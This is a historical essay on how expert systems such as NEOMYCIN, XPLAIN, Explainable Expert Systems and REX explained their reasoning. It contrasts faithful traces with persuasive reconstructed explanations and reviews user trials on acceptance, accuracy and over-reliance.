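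NEOMYCIN left out the justification for its rules. Clancey and Letsinger had listed causal justifications among its intended features, but when Clancey reviewed several expert systems in 1983, including NEOMYCIN, none used the causal models or studies behind its rules when it reasoned. NEOMYCIN's strategy was also not fully explicit, because some meta-rules came in a fixed order and the program contained no reason for that order. The unexplained ordering had moved from the medical rules to the strategic ones. This was a large improvement, since a few general rules are easier to inspect than hundreds of specific ones, but there was still a part of the program that it could not explain.

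The Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Institute sponsored the explanation research through their programmes on personnel and training. The aim was to teach diagnosis, and the builders did not present NEOMYCIN as protection against a dangerous program.

Ten years later, Clancey (1993) had doubts about the whole enterprise. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, he recalls labelling a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows" and suggests a more accurate title: "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know". The group had thought of knowledge as something experts carried in their heads, builders copied into rules, and users received. Clancey now saw the rules as a model that a few people had made for a purpose. He saw a justification as a record of why they had designed the model that way, including what had been wrong with the previous version.

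On this view, a user needs to know who made the model, what it leaves out or oversimplifies, and when to distrust it. A rule trace contains none of this, and even a causal justification may omit it. Clancey wrote that, in hindsight, the first step should have been to give students MYCIN itself and challenge them to find cases where it failed and explain why. That exercise is closer to a safety test than anything GUIDON did, because it rewards people for finding the program's limits.

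### Fitting a causal explanation to the user

Even a complete causal account is little use to someone who cannot follow it. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, built a prototype that adjusted the detail of its explanations to the user's expertise. They gave each concept in the knowledge base separate scores for complexity and importance. Users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program mentioned concepts whose complexity was between the user's rating and two points above it, and linked them across the concepts it left out.

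Their example is how overactive parathyroid glands lead to kidney stones. The full chain runs through a chemical messenger, the cells that break down bone, bone loss, high blood calcium and high urinary calcium. A user with a rating of 3 learned only that the glands raise blood calcium and that this causes stones. If that user asked for more detail, the program raised its upper limit on complexity by two points and added bone loss and urinary calcium. A user with a rating of 6 also learned about the bone cells. The program still mentioned blood calcium to that user, although the concept was below the user's complexity range, because its importance score was 8. A score at least two points above the user's rating overrode the complexity limits.

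These shortened answers stayed faithful because they left out steps without inventing any. The prototype could also explain why a conclusion was uncertain. When a user asked why a pigment in the fluid around a fetus suggested that the fetus's blood cells were breaking down, it described how the pigment got into the fluid and listed other possible sources, such as the mother's blood. That helps a doctor disagree with the program, although Wallis and Shortliffe list persuading users to accept unexpected advice among the purposes of explanation.

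The method depended on scores the builders assigned by hand and on users who could judge their own expertise. The prototype had no English interface, so users had to type in a fixed format. The published dialogues are tidied versions of these exchanges.

### XPLAIN: keeping the reasons when the program is written

William Swartout's doctoral work at MIT addressed the loss of the reasons behind a program's steps. The programmer knows these reasons while writing the program, but they disappear because the finished program can run without them. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares this to a cook who can follow a recipe and bake a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. Swartout had a computer write the expert system and save the reasons for each step as it went.

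The test case was the Digitalis Advisor, an MIT program developed with help from Anthony Gorry, whose essay had influenced MYCIN's builders. Digitalis is a heart drug. The dose that helps is close to the dose that poisons, and patients vary in how much they can tolerate. Too much can increase the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. This can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening disturbance of the heartbeat. Low potassium and high calcium in the blood also increase automaticity, so a patient with either needs less digitalis.

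The old Advisor could translate its own code and traces into English. In informal trials in 1979, Swartout sat with medical students and fellows as they used it, and answered their questions himself. They asked how the program worked something out, why its actions made sense, and what its questions meant. The Advisor's explanation facility could answer only the first kind of question.

#### How XPLAIN wrote the program

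XPLAIN drew on two bodies of knowledge. The domain model held facts about the heart and the drug as a network of causes, including the fact that high calcium increases automaticity. It contained no instructions. The domain principles held general methods, such as how to allow for a patient's sensitivity to a drug. An automatic programmer, called the Writer, combined the two:

1. The Writer started with the goal "administer digitalis" and broke it into smaller goals. One of these was to anticipate toxicity.
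2. It looked for a domain principle that could achieve that goal. The one it found applied to any drug. It covered any finding that causes a dangerous change which too much of the drug also causes. If the patient has such a finding, the dose should be reduced, and otherwise it should stay the same.
3. The Writer searched the domain model for findings that fitted this description. It found low potassium and high calcium, among others, and made a separate instruction for each.
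4. It then had to decide what to do for a patient with both. A further principle allowed two reductions if neither finding caused the other and their effects added up. If one had caused the other, the program would have reduced the dose twice for a single problem. The principle also required each reduction to multiply the dose by a number below one, because repeated subtraction could have produced a negative dose. In one example, high calcium multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8, giving 0.20.
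5. The Writer continued until every goal had become a basic operation, such as a multiplication. These operations formed the program that doctors would use.

As it worked, the Writer saved a tree that linked each operation to the goal above it, along with the principle it had applied and the facts that had matched. Swartout called this record the refinement structure.

#### Two answers to the same question

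When either version of the Advisor prompted for the patient's calcium level, the user could type "why?". The old version's response listed its top goal of beginning therapy, the step of checking sensitivities, and its current task of checking sensitivity due to calcium. This trace was accurate, but it gave the doctor no reason to think that calcium matters.

The version written by XPLAIN replied that it was anticipating digitalis toxicity and that, because high calcium increases automaticity, it would reduce the dose if calcium was high, as it did for low potassium. The answer was short because the user had already asked about potassium and been told that increased automaticity may lead to fibrillation and that digitalis also increases automaticity.

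To produce such an answer, XPLAIN found the current operation in the tree and moved up past any steps its builder had marked as interesting only to programmers. It stated the goal above, translated the pattern from the domain principle with "high calcium" filled in, and then described the action. Skipping the marked steps removed a lot of clutter. When the old Advisor explained a thyroid check, it had listed every update to its internal records, and its only indication that it would lower the dose was a mention of a "factor of reduction".

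An XPLAIN justification is faithful in that it reports why an instruction was put in the program. This is an unusual sense of the word, because the Advisor did not use the fact about automaticity during a patient's treatment; the Writer had already used it to produce the program. The justification also could not stop matching the code, as prewritten text can when someone changes one and forgets the other. A false causal link in the domain model would still have produced both a bad instruction and a fluent justification for it, but a cardiologist could see the link and object.

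Swartout even considered using deliberately inaccurate explanations. Teachers often start with a simplified account and correct it later, and Swartout suggested that XPLAIN could do the same by keeping old versions of a program to use as "white lies". Users would learn the simpler method first and then how the current one differed. XPLAIN never did this, and the proposal depends on users always receiving the correction.

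#### An error that the method exposed

The old Advisor treated myxedema, a disease of the underactive thyroid, as a condition that makes the heart more sensitive to digitalis. When Swartout tried to add it to XPLAIN, it did not meet the requirement that its effects add to those of the other sensitivities. He went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so it belonged in the part of the program that calculates how fast the drug leaves the body.

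This is good evidence that designing for explanation can make a program safer, because it exposed a mistake in the medical reasoning of a working program for a potentially lethal drug. But it is only one case, and Swartout does not estimate how much the mistake would have changed any patient's dose. The discovery also came from having to state the reasons in full, before any user had read an explanation.

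Swartout's motives come closer to a safety concern than those of MYCIN's builders. Swartout warned that rules of thumb may give wrong results in unusual cases, and wanted suspicious users to be able to check the reasons. An explanation could also show that someone was using a system beyond the limits of its expertise. The paper only implies the risk of harm, but the implication is clear because it describes digitalis as a possible poison. Adoption was still part of the argument, since Swartout expected most physicians to reject a program that gave only answers. The National Institutes of Health paid for the research.

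### Explainable Expert Systems: follow-up questions

XPLAIN could justify a step, but it couldn't hold a conversation. Swartout moved to the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, where a group developed the approach into the Explainable Expert Systems project. DARPA funded it through a NASA research centre. Paris's final report to the sponsors, *Explainable Expert Systems*, gives the project two goals, neither stated as a safety concern: to widen the range of explanations that expert systems could offer, and to make the systems easier to maintain and extend.

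The main example was the Program Enhancement Advisor, which suggested improvements to Lisp programs. One suggestion was to replace the command "setq" with "setf". A conventional expert system would have stored this as a rule. The new system derived it from a general plan for improving a quality of a program by applying changes that enhance that quality. When it had no plan for a goal, it used its definitions to restate the goal. For instance, it defined a change that helps maintenance as one that replaces a command with a more general one. Setf can assign a value to more kinds of storage location than setq can, so the replacement qualified. As in XPLAIN, the system saved each step of the derivation.

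Paris admits that some programmers will disagree that this replacement makes a program easier to maintain, but argues that the reason is most useful to those programmers. A trace would show them only that a rule applied, whereas the reason shows them that the system equates "more general" with "easier to maintain", so they can decide that it is wrong.

The larger advance was that the system also planned its explanations and saved the plans. Its text planner started from an intended effect, such as getting the user to make the replacement. It could recommend the change, persuade the user to make it or explain how to make it. At first it only recommended the change. If the user asked "why?", it set a new goal of persuading the user, searched the saved derivation for goals that the change served, and chose the most specific one it assumed the user shared, which in this case was making the program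 easier to maintain.

If the user then asked "why?" again, MYCIN's method would have moved up a level and explained why anyone wanted a maintainable program. Most people would be asking why setf makes it more maintainable. The planner could choose that meaning because it had a record of what it had just told the user. It answered with the definition and the difference between the two commands. When the user asked about a technical term and responded to the definition with "Huh?", the planner's record showed that a definition had failed, so it gave examples instead.

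This dialogue deals with all three faults from the Stanford seminars. The system justified its advice, used the earlier conversation and worked out what an ambiguous question meant. Paris also considers the explanations guaranteed to be accurate, because the system generated them from its own knowledge. That is true of their content, but a planner whose goal is to persuade can select the facts that favour its recommendation and mislead by leaving out others, even if every statement is true.

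### What it cost to design for explanation

MYCIN's rule trace had taken almost no extra effort to produce, but justifications and strategies required builders to collect knowledge that the program didn't need for its ordinary work. MYCIN performed well without either. Clancey suggested that it may have succeeded because its rules were simple enough to write and test quickly at a time when nobody knew much about building such systems.

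Adding the missing knowledge later was slow. Converting MYCIN's rules to NEOMYCIN's form took many hours with the rules' original authors, who had to help work out what each condition was for. Clancey warned that the new form could require experts to classify their own knowledge, which would take patience and considerable help. Spelling out the conditions behind a rule of thumb could also make a program less robust. Clancey later gave the example of asking general questions before specific ones. Specifying exactly when to do this would require information about how rare each finding is and whether the doctor is in a hurry, and the program might then fail to apply the rule where it would have helped.

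Swartout at first expected automatic programming to be too hard and planned to write the record of reasons by hand. Most of the work turned out to be representing the knowledge, and having the computer write the program after that took little more work. But Swartout had made the task easier by leaving out some difficult parts of automatic programming, such as choosing between possible designs and backing out of dead ends.

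Swartout also considered working backwards from a finished program to the reasons behind it, which would have allowed people to explain systems that weren't designed to be explained. But the analysis would need about as much knowledge as XPLAIN had, and it might find several possible reasons for the same code with no way to tell which was the real one. Swartout therefore thought it better to save the reasons from the start. This practical argument leaves open whether working backwards is worthwhile for an existing program whose reasons nobody recorded.

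Easier maintenance was supposed to make up for the extra work of building these systems. Builders could correct a fact in one place and have the computer rewrite the program, and Swartout expected many of the principles written for digitalis to work for other drugs. Both benefits are plausible, but neither Swartout nor Paris reports measuring them against the extra work at the start. For a company that wanted a working program soon, a trace took much less work. That might have kept the better kinds of explanation from spreading even if statistical methods had never competed with rules.

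None of these systems appears to have reached routine use. Wallis and Shortliffe's program was an experiment, and the published NEOMYCIN consultation came from a reduced version. XPLAIN reproduced major parts of the Digitalis Advisor but left out the routines for judging whether a patient was improving and the model of how the body removes the drug. The Explainable Expert Systems group came closest to reaching outside users. It built prototypes with the computer company DEC, for diagnosing faults in local networks, and with Cedars-Sinai Hospital in Los Angeles, for cardiologists in intensive care. Paris describes these as "demonstration-size" systems. Other laboratories did use the institute's text planner. Researchers in Germany based programs on it that generate text and illustrated presentations, and Johanna Moore, one of its developers, used it in tutoring systems at the University of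 Pittsburgh.

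## REX: explanations built separately from the reasoning

Clancey and Swartout tried to improve explanations by adding knowledge to the expert system itself. In *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989), Wick and Thompson proposed giving the job to a second program, which would treat explaining a conclusion as a new problem and solve it with its own knowledge. They called this reconstructive explanation. *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992) describes their prototype, REX.

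By then it was a familiar complaint that rule traces gave too much detail and ignored what the user already knew. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, also objects that they kept the knowledge base's layout, which was often hard to follow, and repeated a deduction each time the program made it. Gilbert adds that people can learn something general from a trace only if they already know a lot about the rules behind it. An engineer looking for a fault is more likely to have that knowledge than a typical user.

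An earlier program, Weiner's BLAH (1980), had edited the trace to deal with some of these complaints. It deleted whatever the user was assumed to know and broke long explanations into parts with linking phrases, using rules from a study of how people explain things to each other. The content still came from the trace. Wick and Thompson thought a good explanation often had to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add information to support the result.

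REX was modeled on how human experts explain their work. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, points out that experts do not remember many of the details of how they solved a problem. When asked to explain, they combine what they remember with other knowledge, such as textbook material. Wick suggests that the freedom to do this may be part of why human explanations are so good.

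One weakness of the comparison is that people reconstruct their reasoning because they have no full record of it, whereas an expert system can keep one. A wrong reconstruction may also satisfy listeners, as the claim that bacteria "eat" glucose satisfied medical students.

### How REX works

Adding one bad rule to the garden-pump program can show what REX's stages do. Suppose the shop once sold a model whose motors wore out early, and somebody added Rule 5: if the pump is more than five years old, then the motor is dead. The program tries Rule 5 before Rule 2, which checks whether the socket has power. A customer reports that a six-year-old pump is silent. Rule 5 applies, then Rule 4, and the program advises the customer to replace the pump without checking the socket.

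Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, describe the stages of REX. Applied to the pump, they would run roughly as follows:

1. **Cues.** The expert system produces a set of clues about its reasoning. Here they are that the pump is silent, that it is six years old, that the motor is dead and that the customer should replace the pump.
2. **Filter.** A filter determines which clues go forward. A strict setting would keep all four, while a loose one might drop the pump's age.
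3. **Search for an account.** The explanation module looks in its own body of knowledge for ideas that connect and justify the remaining clues. With the age gone, it might use the fact that a motor with power normally makes some noise.
4. **Translation.** Another module puts the result into English.

The filter let one system serve different audiences. *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) notes that people could specify how closely REX's explanation should follow the trace. An engineer could get nearly the full record, and a customer a looser account.

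### A persuasive account of a mistake

On the loose setting, the customer might read: "Your pump makes no sound. A working motor hums even when something blocks it, so the motor has failed and you need a new pump." This explanation is clear, and a repairer might well give it. But it assumes that the socket has power, which nobody has checked. The customer's fuse has blown, so the new pump will be silent too.

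The rule trace would be less well written, but it would show that the program concluded the motor was dead solely because the pump was more than five years old.

The trace is faithful, because it reports what actually produced the output. The account about humming isn't, even though the program did reach the conclusion that the account defends. Faithfulness is different from truth. The trace faithfully reports a bad rule, which is why it helps someone find the fault. An unfaithful account can also consist entirely of true statements. (Researchers now ask the same question about the reasoning that language models write before they answer.)

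An unfaithful account also misleads people about what the program will do next. A manager who read the account about humming would expect the program to declare a silent new pump faulty for the same reason. The program would instead go on to Rule 2 and ask about the socket.

The extent of this danger in REX depended on the filter. If the explanation had to include the pump's age, the module would have needed a reason why a six-year-old motor must be dead. It would have either shown the customer a weak reason or failed to find one, and either result would have been a warning. Shortening an explanation is less risky than rebuilding it. Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype only left out steps, whereas REX could add steps that the expert system had never taken.

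### Introspecting or concocting

Researchers argued about this approach for several years. Wick recalls heated discussions at workshops in 1988 and 1990 about whether explanation was a primary task, on the same level as solving the original problem. By a third workshop, in 1993, most participants agreed that it was. They also thought reconstruction raised difficult issues, and Wick admitted that serious questions remained open.

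B. Chandrasekaran's group at Ohio State University spent four years researching explanation with DARPA funding. *Explanation and the Theory of Expert Problem Solving* (Chandrasekaran, 1990) describes two ways a program can explain its decisions. It can do so by "introspecting", which means examining the record of its own problem solving, or by "concocting", which means producing a justification that makes the decision plausible but does not depend on how the program reached it.

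Chandrasekaran accepted that concocting an explanation was sometimes necessary, because a program might have no record of its reasoning, or only one that users could not understand. The report compares a concocted explanation to a mathematical proof, which persuades readers without showing how the mathematician found the theorem. The comparison is only partly convincing. A valid proof guarantees that the theorem is true, however it was found, but a diagnosis can be wrong even when every step of the argument for it is sensible. It is therefore still useful to know what the program relied on.

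The Ohio State group chose introspection and tried to make the record itself easier to understand. They built systems from components that each did a recognisable type of reasoning, such as classification. In one illustration, a user asks why a medical system did not consider portal hypertension (high pressure in the veins leading to the liver). The system answers that portal hypertension is a circulatory disease, that it had already ruled out circulatory diseases, and that its strategy is to skip the special cases of any category it has ruled out. The answer is readable and faithful to the system's reasoning, but only because the builders had designed the system to reason in those terms.

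Michael Tanner, a doctoral student in the group, objected directly to Wick's method in a thesis summary printed with Chandrasekaran's report. Tanner wrote that the justifier runs only after the problem solver has finished, and that its argument need have no relationship to the reasoning that produced the answer. But Tanner also considered Wick's work the closest anyone had come to the thesis's aim of showing users that a conclusion met the goals of diagnosis.

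The group did not always insist on faithfulness either. Another of its doctoral students, Anne Keuneke, worked on generating plausible causal chains from a disease to its symptoms, whether or not the system had used causal reasoning to reach the diagnosis. So the two sides disagreed more about how much of an explanation should consist of such material than about whether a program may ever add it.

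Swartout's group took a third approach with the Explainable Expert Systems framework. In *Explanations in knowledge systems*, Swartout, Paris and Moore shared Wick and Thompson's aim of telling users things that no trace contained. But they drew the extra material from the knowledge that had shaped the program, as XPLAIN had done. Swartout had seen that someone working backwards from finished code may find several reasons that fit equally well. A program that reconstructs an explanation from a few clues has the same problem. Wick thought XPLAIN's explanations were excellent but best suited to the engineers who maintained a system.

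### Does the user need to know how the program reasoned?

The fullest defence of reconstruction came from Kühn and Birk in Germany, who built RIETO, a program that made no use of the trace. RIETO explained plans for cutting metal parts on a lathe. It drew on rules and notes they had collected from textbooks, old cases and experts, including material the planning program did not use. In a sample session, the user selects the size of a cutting insert and clicks "Why?". RIETO displays a rule that cuts of a certain kind call for a square insert of size 15. Clicking "Source?" shows the title of the textbook the rule came from.

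Kühn and Birk ask whether this deceives the user. They agree that developers need a trace, because developers have to verify that the system works correctly, but they argue that a machinist mostly needs to know whether the plan is good. They distinguish three plans: the one that would work best in practice, the one that the system produced, and the one for which the explainer can make the strongest case. The machinist suffers if either of the last two is far from the best plan, but it matters much less whether those two match each other. Kühn and Birk also expect the explainer's judgements to be better than the planner's, because the explainer can consider one setting at a time and use knowledge that the planner had to ignore to finish.

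This argument works only if the explainer can contradict the plan. RIETO could do so to some extent: if no applicable rule supported a setting, it reported this and listed the rules that favoured something else. But when the applicable rules conflicted, "Why?" returned only those that agreed with the plan, a bias that Kühn and Birk acknowledge. To see the opposing rules, the user had to ask "Why not?" about a particular alternative or click "Info?" for all the applicable rules. The explainer and the planner also shared a knowledge base, so a false rule could cause errors in both. The assumption that it is better to look at one setting at a time is also doubtful for a lathe, where a good cutting speed depends on the other settings.

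Still, Kühn and Birk were right that users need to check the conclusion as well as the reasoning. Tanner discusses a published case in which a physician had to explain a patient's enlarged liver. The physician considered five types of cause, ruled out three with reasons, and chose a liver tumour over an infection. The argument was orderly, but an autopsy showed that the main illness was pancreatic cancer. The patient's blood had contained a sharply raised level of amylase, an enzyme the pancreas produces, and the physician had not included it among the findings to explain. Tanner says that if someone had asked about it, the physician could only have admitted the mistake.

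Even a perfectly faithful report of the physician's thinking would not have mentioned the amylase, because the physician had not taken it into account. A question about evidence that the argument left out could have exposed the mistake. Tanner derived a list of such questions from the ways a diagnosis can fail, such as whether the doctor had considered enough possible causes or ruled one out wrongly. A second program could usefully check a diagnosis with these questions, without any information about how the first program had reasoned. But it would have to be built to test the diagnosis, because a program built only to justify it would not need to mention the amylase.

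Wick saw some of this potential and proposed two uses for reconstruction. An expert system could become more confident in a hypothesis if several methods of reasoning supported it. Trying to justify a rule that a system had learned from experience might also reveal exceptions that the learning process had missed. Wick does not report results for either proposal.

### What reconstruction offered builders

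In Davis's view, the need for explanation limited how a program could work. Reconstruction might loosen those limits. Wick suggests that builders might need to worry less about whether end users could follow a system's strategy. If the strategy was too complicated for a particular user, the explainer could present the solution using a simpler approach instead.

REX is relevant to the claim that better capability pushed explanation aside. While most of the systems in question still ran on hand-written rules, researchers who cared about explanation were already suggesting that a program could use a method its users did not understand and still give them an explanation. A builder who accepted this idea could later have adopted a more accurate but less readable method without feeling that anything had been lost.

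The stated motives were again mostly practical. Wick says that user acceptance and ease of maintenance drove explanation research. Kühn and Birk mainly wanted to raise users' confidence in the plans, though they hoped RIETO would also prompt justified doubts. Chandrasekaran comes closer to a safety concern in saying that explanations should let people evaluate whether to accept a conclusion, and the group's applications included an adviser for nuclear power plant operators. But the report's reasons for explanation are users' confidence and debugging, and it mentions no harm that explanation would prevent.

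Evidence that REX served users better is thin. In 1989 Wick and Thompson argued that their model was a significant improvement on traditional methods, and in 1994 Wick wrote that the REX work had demonstrated improved explanations, but his article cites no comparison in which people used both kinds of explanation. Kühn and Birk give a sample session with RIETO but report no trial. Many users would plausibly have preferred REX's accounts to a trace, because traces were hard to read. But the customer with the blown fuse would probably have preferred the account about humming too, so a fair test would need to include cases in which the expert system was wrong and count how often people noticed.

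## What trials with users found, from 1981 to 2026

Satisfaction is a poor measure of whether explanations help people, because the customer with the blown fuse would probably have been satisfied with a misleading one. Trials can instead measure acceptance (how readily users follow a program's advice), task accuracy (how often their final decisions are correct), and over-reliance (following advice that is wrong). An explanation can improve one of these and make another worse.

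Suppose an assistant at the pump shop judges whether each of 100 returned pumps is worth repairing. Working alone, the assistant judges 70 of them correctly. A program judges 80 correctly, and its mistakes are independent of the assistant's. On average, both are right on 56 pumps and both are wrong on 6. They disagree on the other 38, where the program is right 24 times and the assistant 14 times.

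An assistant who always follows the program gets 80 right and repeats all 20 of its mistakes. An assistant who tosses a coin whenever they disagree gets about 19 of the 38 disagreements right, for a total of about 75. To beat the program, the assistant has to choose correctly in more than 24 of the disagreements. An explanation can help with that choice, or it can expose one of the 6 mistakes that the assistant and the program share.

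*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* made the general argument in 1989 that users who can't tell when a program is likely to be wrong would do better to always accept or always ignore its advice than to weigh it case by case. Weighing it case by case, they can even do worse than they would alone, although the program by itself outperforms them. In the shop, this would happen if users chose correctly in fewer than 14 of the 38 disagreements, which could occur if the program's mistakes came with its most convincing explanations.

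### What physicians said they wanted

MYCIN's builders expected doctors to demand explanations, and a survey seemed to prove them right. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, report the answers of 146 physicians to a questionnaire about programs that give medical advice. The physicians rated 15 statements about what such a program should do, on a scale from −2 to 2. These are nine of them:

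| A program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| make tests and treatments more cost-efficient | 0.85 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
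| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

Physicians rated the statement about explanation highest of the 15. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, even if it was impressively accurate. The ratings don't establish that, because both statements about accuracy required perfection, and physicians may have rated them lower simply because no consultant is perfect. No statement described a program as accurate as a specialist, and physicians didn't have to choose between a program that explained more and one that made fewer mistakes.

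The sample was also weighted towards physicians interested in computing. Of the 146, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, taught by researchers who were developing such programs. The other 61 came from a random sample of Stanford faculty and affiliated local doctors, of whom 41% replied. However, the two groups' demands did not differ noticeably. Half of those on the course filled in the questionnaire again afterwards. Their average demand had risen from 0.44 to 0.72, but their order of priorities was the same. The wish for explanations was therefore fairly stable, at least among doctors near Stanford.

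The questionnaire had no question about why physicians wanted explanations. Their other answers give little sign that they feared the programs. On average they thought it unlikely that computer malfunctions would make the programs unreliable, and slightly unlikely that the programs would cause serious legal or ethical problems. But they expected patients to blame the programs for mistakes in treatment.

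The builders treated the survey as confirming what they had believed since the early 1970s. (*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* puts the number of physicians surveyed at 200.) But a doctor who sincerely wants a program to be able to explain itself might still never ask it for an explanation.

### Which explanations people opened

By the early 1990s, explanation facilities were standard in expert systems. In the 1993 doctoral thesis *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems*, Dhaliwal complained that people had taken the need for explanations for granted since MYCIN. Dhaliwal wrote that there was no evidence that users opened the explanations or benefited from them.

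Dhaliwal had 80 novices and experts make judgements with an expert system for financial analysis. They could ask for "why", "how" and strategic explanations, some before the system gave its conclusions and some after, and they used the later ones significantly more. They also chose "why" and "how" explanations significantly more often than strategic ones. This is discouraging for NEOMYCIN's approach, although people seeking advice may want different things from students learning to diagnose. Experts and novices opened similar proportions of the explanations but preferred different types.

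People opened the fewest explanations when they agreed with the system very strongly or hardly at all. This is a sensible way to save time, but it is a problem for safety. In the shop, the assistant would be least likely to check the 6 pumps that both the assistant and the program get wrong, because nothing about them would seem odd.

*The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations* (Dhaliwal and Benbasat, 1996) turned this work into a framework for further experiments. It lists three likely influences on whether people seek explanations: their expertise, the types of explanation on offer and how far they agree with the system. It then separates effects on the use of explanations, on learning, on perceptions of the system and on people's judgements. Separating perceptions from judgements was an improvement on asking people what they wanted. But the framework had no separate category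 for over-reliance, so a researcher could follow it without ever checking what users did with bad advice.

Users may have more reason to open explanations when they have to do some of the work. *Explanations from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* describes a field experiment with 41 users of a personal financial planning system. They used explanations more when the task required them to solve the problem together with the system. Unlike most experiments from this period, this one used a system already in operation.

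Gregor and Benbasat's 1999 review of the accumulated studies, *Explanations from intelligent systems*, found that explanations matter to users who notice something anomalous, want to learn, or need a particular piece of knowledge to help solve the problem. Users will not open an explanation if it takes too much effort, so Gregor and Benbasat recommended showing explanations automatically where this would not get in the way, or putting them behind a link. They also wanted explanations to deal with the case at hand.

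A doctoral experiment, *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, compared explanations that appeared automatically with explanations that users had to request, and concluded that even the effort of a single keystroke may affect whether someone looks. MYCIN's users had to type a whole word, and they had to suspect that there was something worth asking about. The physicians who put explanation at the top of their list had not had to make even that much effort.

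### Explanations that made advice more acceptable

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, tested whether explanations change people's minds. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing. The system offered a trace of its reasoning, a justification for it, or an account of its strategy, roughly the types of explanation that MYCIN, XPLAIN and NEOMYCIN, respectively, had added. The explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes most.

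This supports the complaint that a bare rule trace leaves out what people most want to know. But 20 auditors is a small group, and a change in their beliefs doesn't show that their audits improved. Ye and Johnson expected the result to hold in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Users in those fields would also find it hardest to notice when a persuasive justification supported a wrong conclusion.

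The doctoral experiment on keystrokes also found that justifications had a strong effect on users' opinions of the expert system. Users who received them rated it higher on most measures, including ease of use. A justification does not make a program easier to operate, so some of these ratings probably reflected general goodwill. This is a reason to distrust questionnaires as evidence that an explanation worked.

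MYCIN's builders listed persuasion among their five purposes, so they would count making advice more acceptable as a success. An auditor's client benefits from this only if the advice is right.

### Did users make better decisions?

Dhaliwal's experiment measured accuracy as well as use. People who opened more of the explanations given after a conclusion made more accurate judgements, but they did not rate the explanations as more useful. Opening more of the explanations given before the conclusion had no effect on accuracy, though people who did so gave higher ratings of usefulness. A company that chose explanations by its customers' ratings would therefore have kept the ones that had no effect on accuracy.

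However, the participants chose how many explanations to open. Careful people may open more explanations and also make better judgements, so the explanations may be only part of the reason for the better judgements.

A second thesis from the same university offers stronger evidence. Mao's *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations* (1995) compared two versions of an expert system for financial analysis that contained the same information. One gave explanations as ordinary text, and the other as hypertext with links to the background knowledge behind a recommendation. The participants were 26 experienced professionals and 29 accounting students. The hypertext significantly improved the accuracy of their decisions, and both experts and novices asked for more of the deeper explanations when they could reach them through links.

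Mao also asked participants to think aloud. Without the background knowledge, they could find a recommendation hard to understand, especially when it involved an unfamiliar concept. This plausibly explains the gain in accuracy. It also suggests that a bad result in another trial might be due to poor access rather than to the explanations themselves. The experiment did not remove explanations, so the gain came from making them easier to reach.

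Some of the best results came from programs that did not explain individual pieces of advice. Mueller and colleagues describe an experiment in which people with little expertise did better with a statistics program when its designers had based the screen layout on a model of how experts reason. They also describe a test of SHERLOCK, a program that taught people to find faults in electronic circuits. Apprentices with three years' experience who had trained on it outperformed technicians with ten years or more. About 25 hours of training improved performance as much as four years on the job.

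The researcher who tested SHERLOCK attributed its success to realistic practice. This fits Clancey's later view that students should have learned by looking for MYCIN's failures. But SHERLOCK's success is evidence for teaching people a skill, and only indirect evidence for telling them why a program reached a conclusion.

### Agreeing with advice that is wrong

People do not always judge an expert system's advice by its content. *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, by Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga, found that 84 participants considered expert systems more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same arguments. Participants also thought a problem was easier when the advice took the form of if-then rules and they believed it came from an expert system. MYCIN's explanations also took the form of if-then rules. The appearance of a rule trace may persuade less careful readers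 that they don't need to check it for errors, even though it gives careful readers the means to find them.

In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, Dijkstra (1999) studied over-reliance in an experiment that used the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory from social psychology, to explain why users agree with an expert system that is wrong. According to the theory, people sometimes think through an argument and sometimes go by cues that take less effort, such as whether the source seems expert. An explanation helps users catch a mistake only if they think it through, and for those who go by cues, the presence of an explanation may itself be a reason to trust the system.

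This study was unusual for its time. The other trials from the 1990s mainly reported which explanations people opened, what they thought of the system and how accurate their judgements were. Those results don't show how many wrong recommendations users caught only because of an explanation, which is the number most needed to defend explanation facilities as a safety measure.

These trials also did not report how a faithful explanation compared with a persuasive reconstruction like REX's. Users might have preferred the reconstruction and made more mistakes with it, or they might have done just as well. Many of the participants were accountants, auditors or students working on financial problems in a laboratory, so the results may not apply to a doctor with a sick patient. The trials mostly left out the systems' builders, who may have benefited most from explanations. Clancey (2019) recalls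 that the MYCIN team used the program's explanations every day to refine its models of disease and diagnosis, though this is first-hand testimony rather than a measurement.

All this weakens the claim that the field discarded a working safety measure. When expert systems went out of fashion, nobody had shown whether explanation facilities protected users from bad advice. If researchers had regarded explanation mainly as protection, they would have had good reason to test whether it worked.

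### DARPA's programme and a warning from the veterans

DARPA's XAI programme, which began in 2017, gave researchers money and a reason to run more trials. It concentrated on deep neural networks and other learned models. In their review for the programme, Mueller and colleagues describe the problem as one of accountability, because a manager can understand a simple statistical model and defend its results to executives, shareholders and regulators, but cannot do the same for a deep network.

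The review treats persuasion differently from MYCIN's builders. It accepts persuasion as a goal only when it comes from understanding how the AI works, what mistakes it can make and what safety measures surround it. An explanation that won a user's trust but left out the system's weaknesses would fail by this standard.

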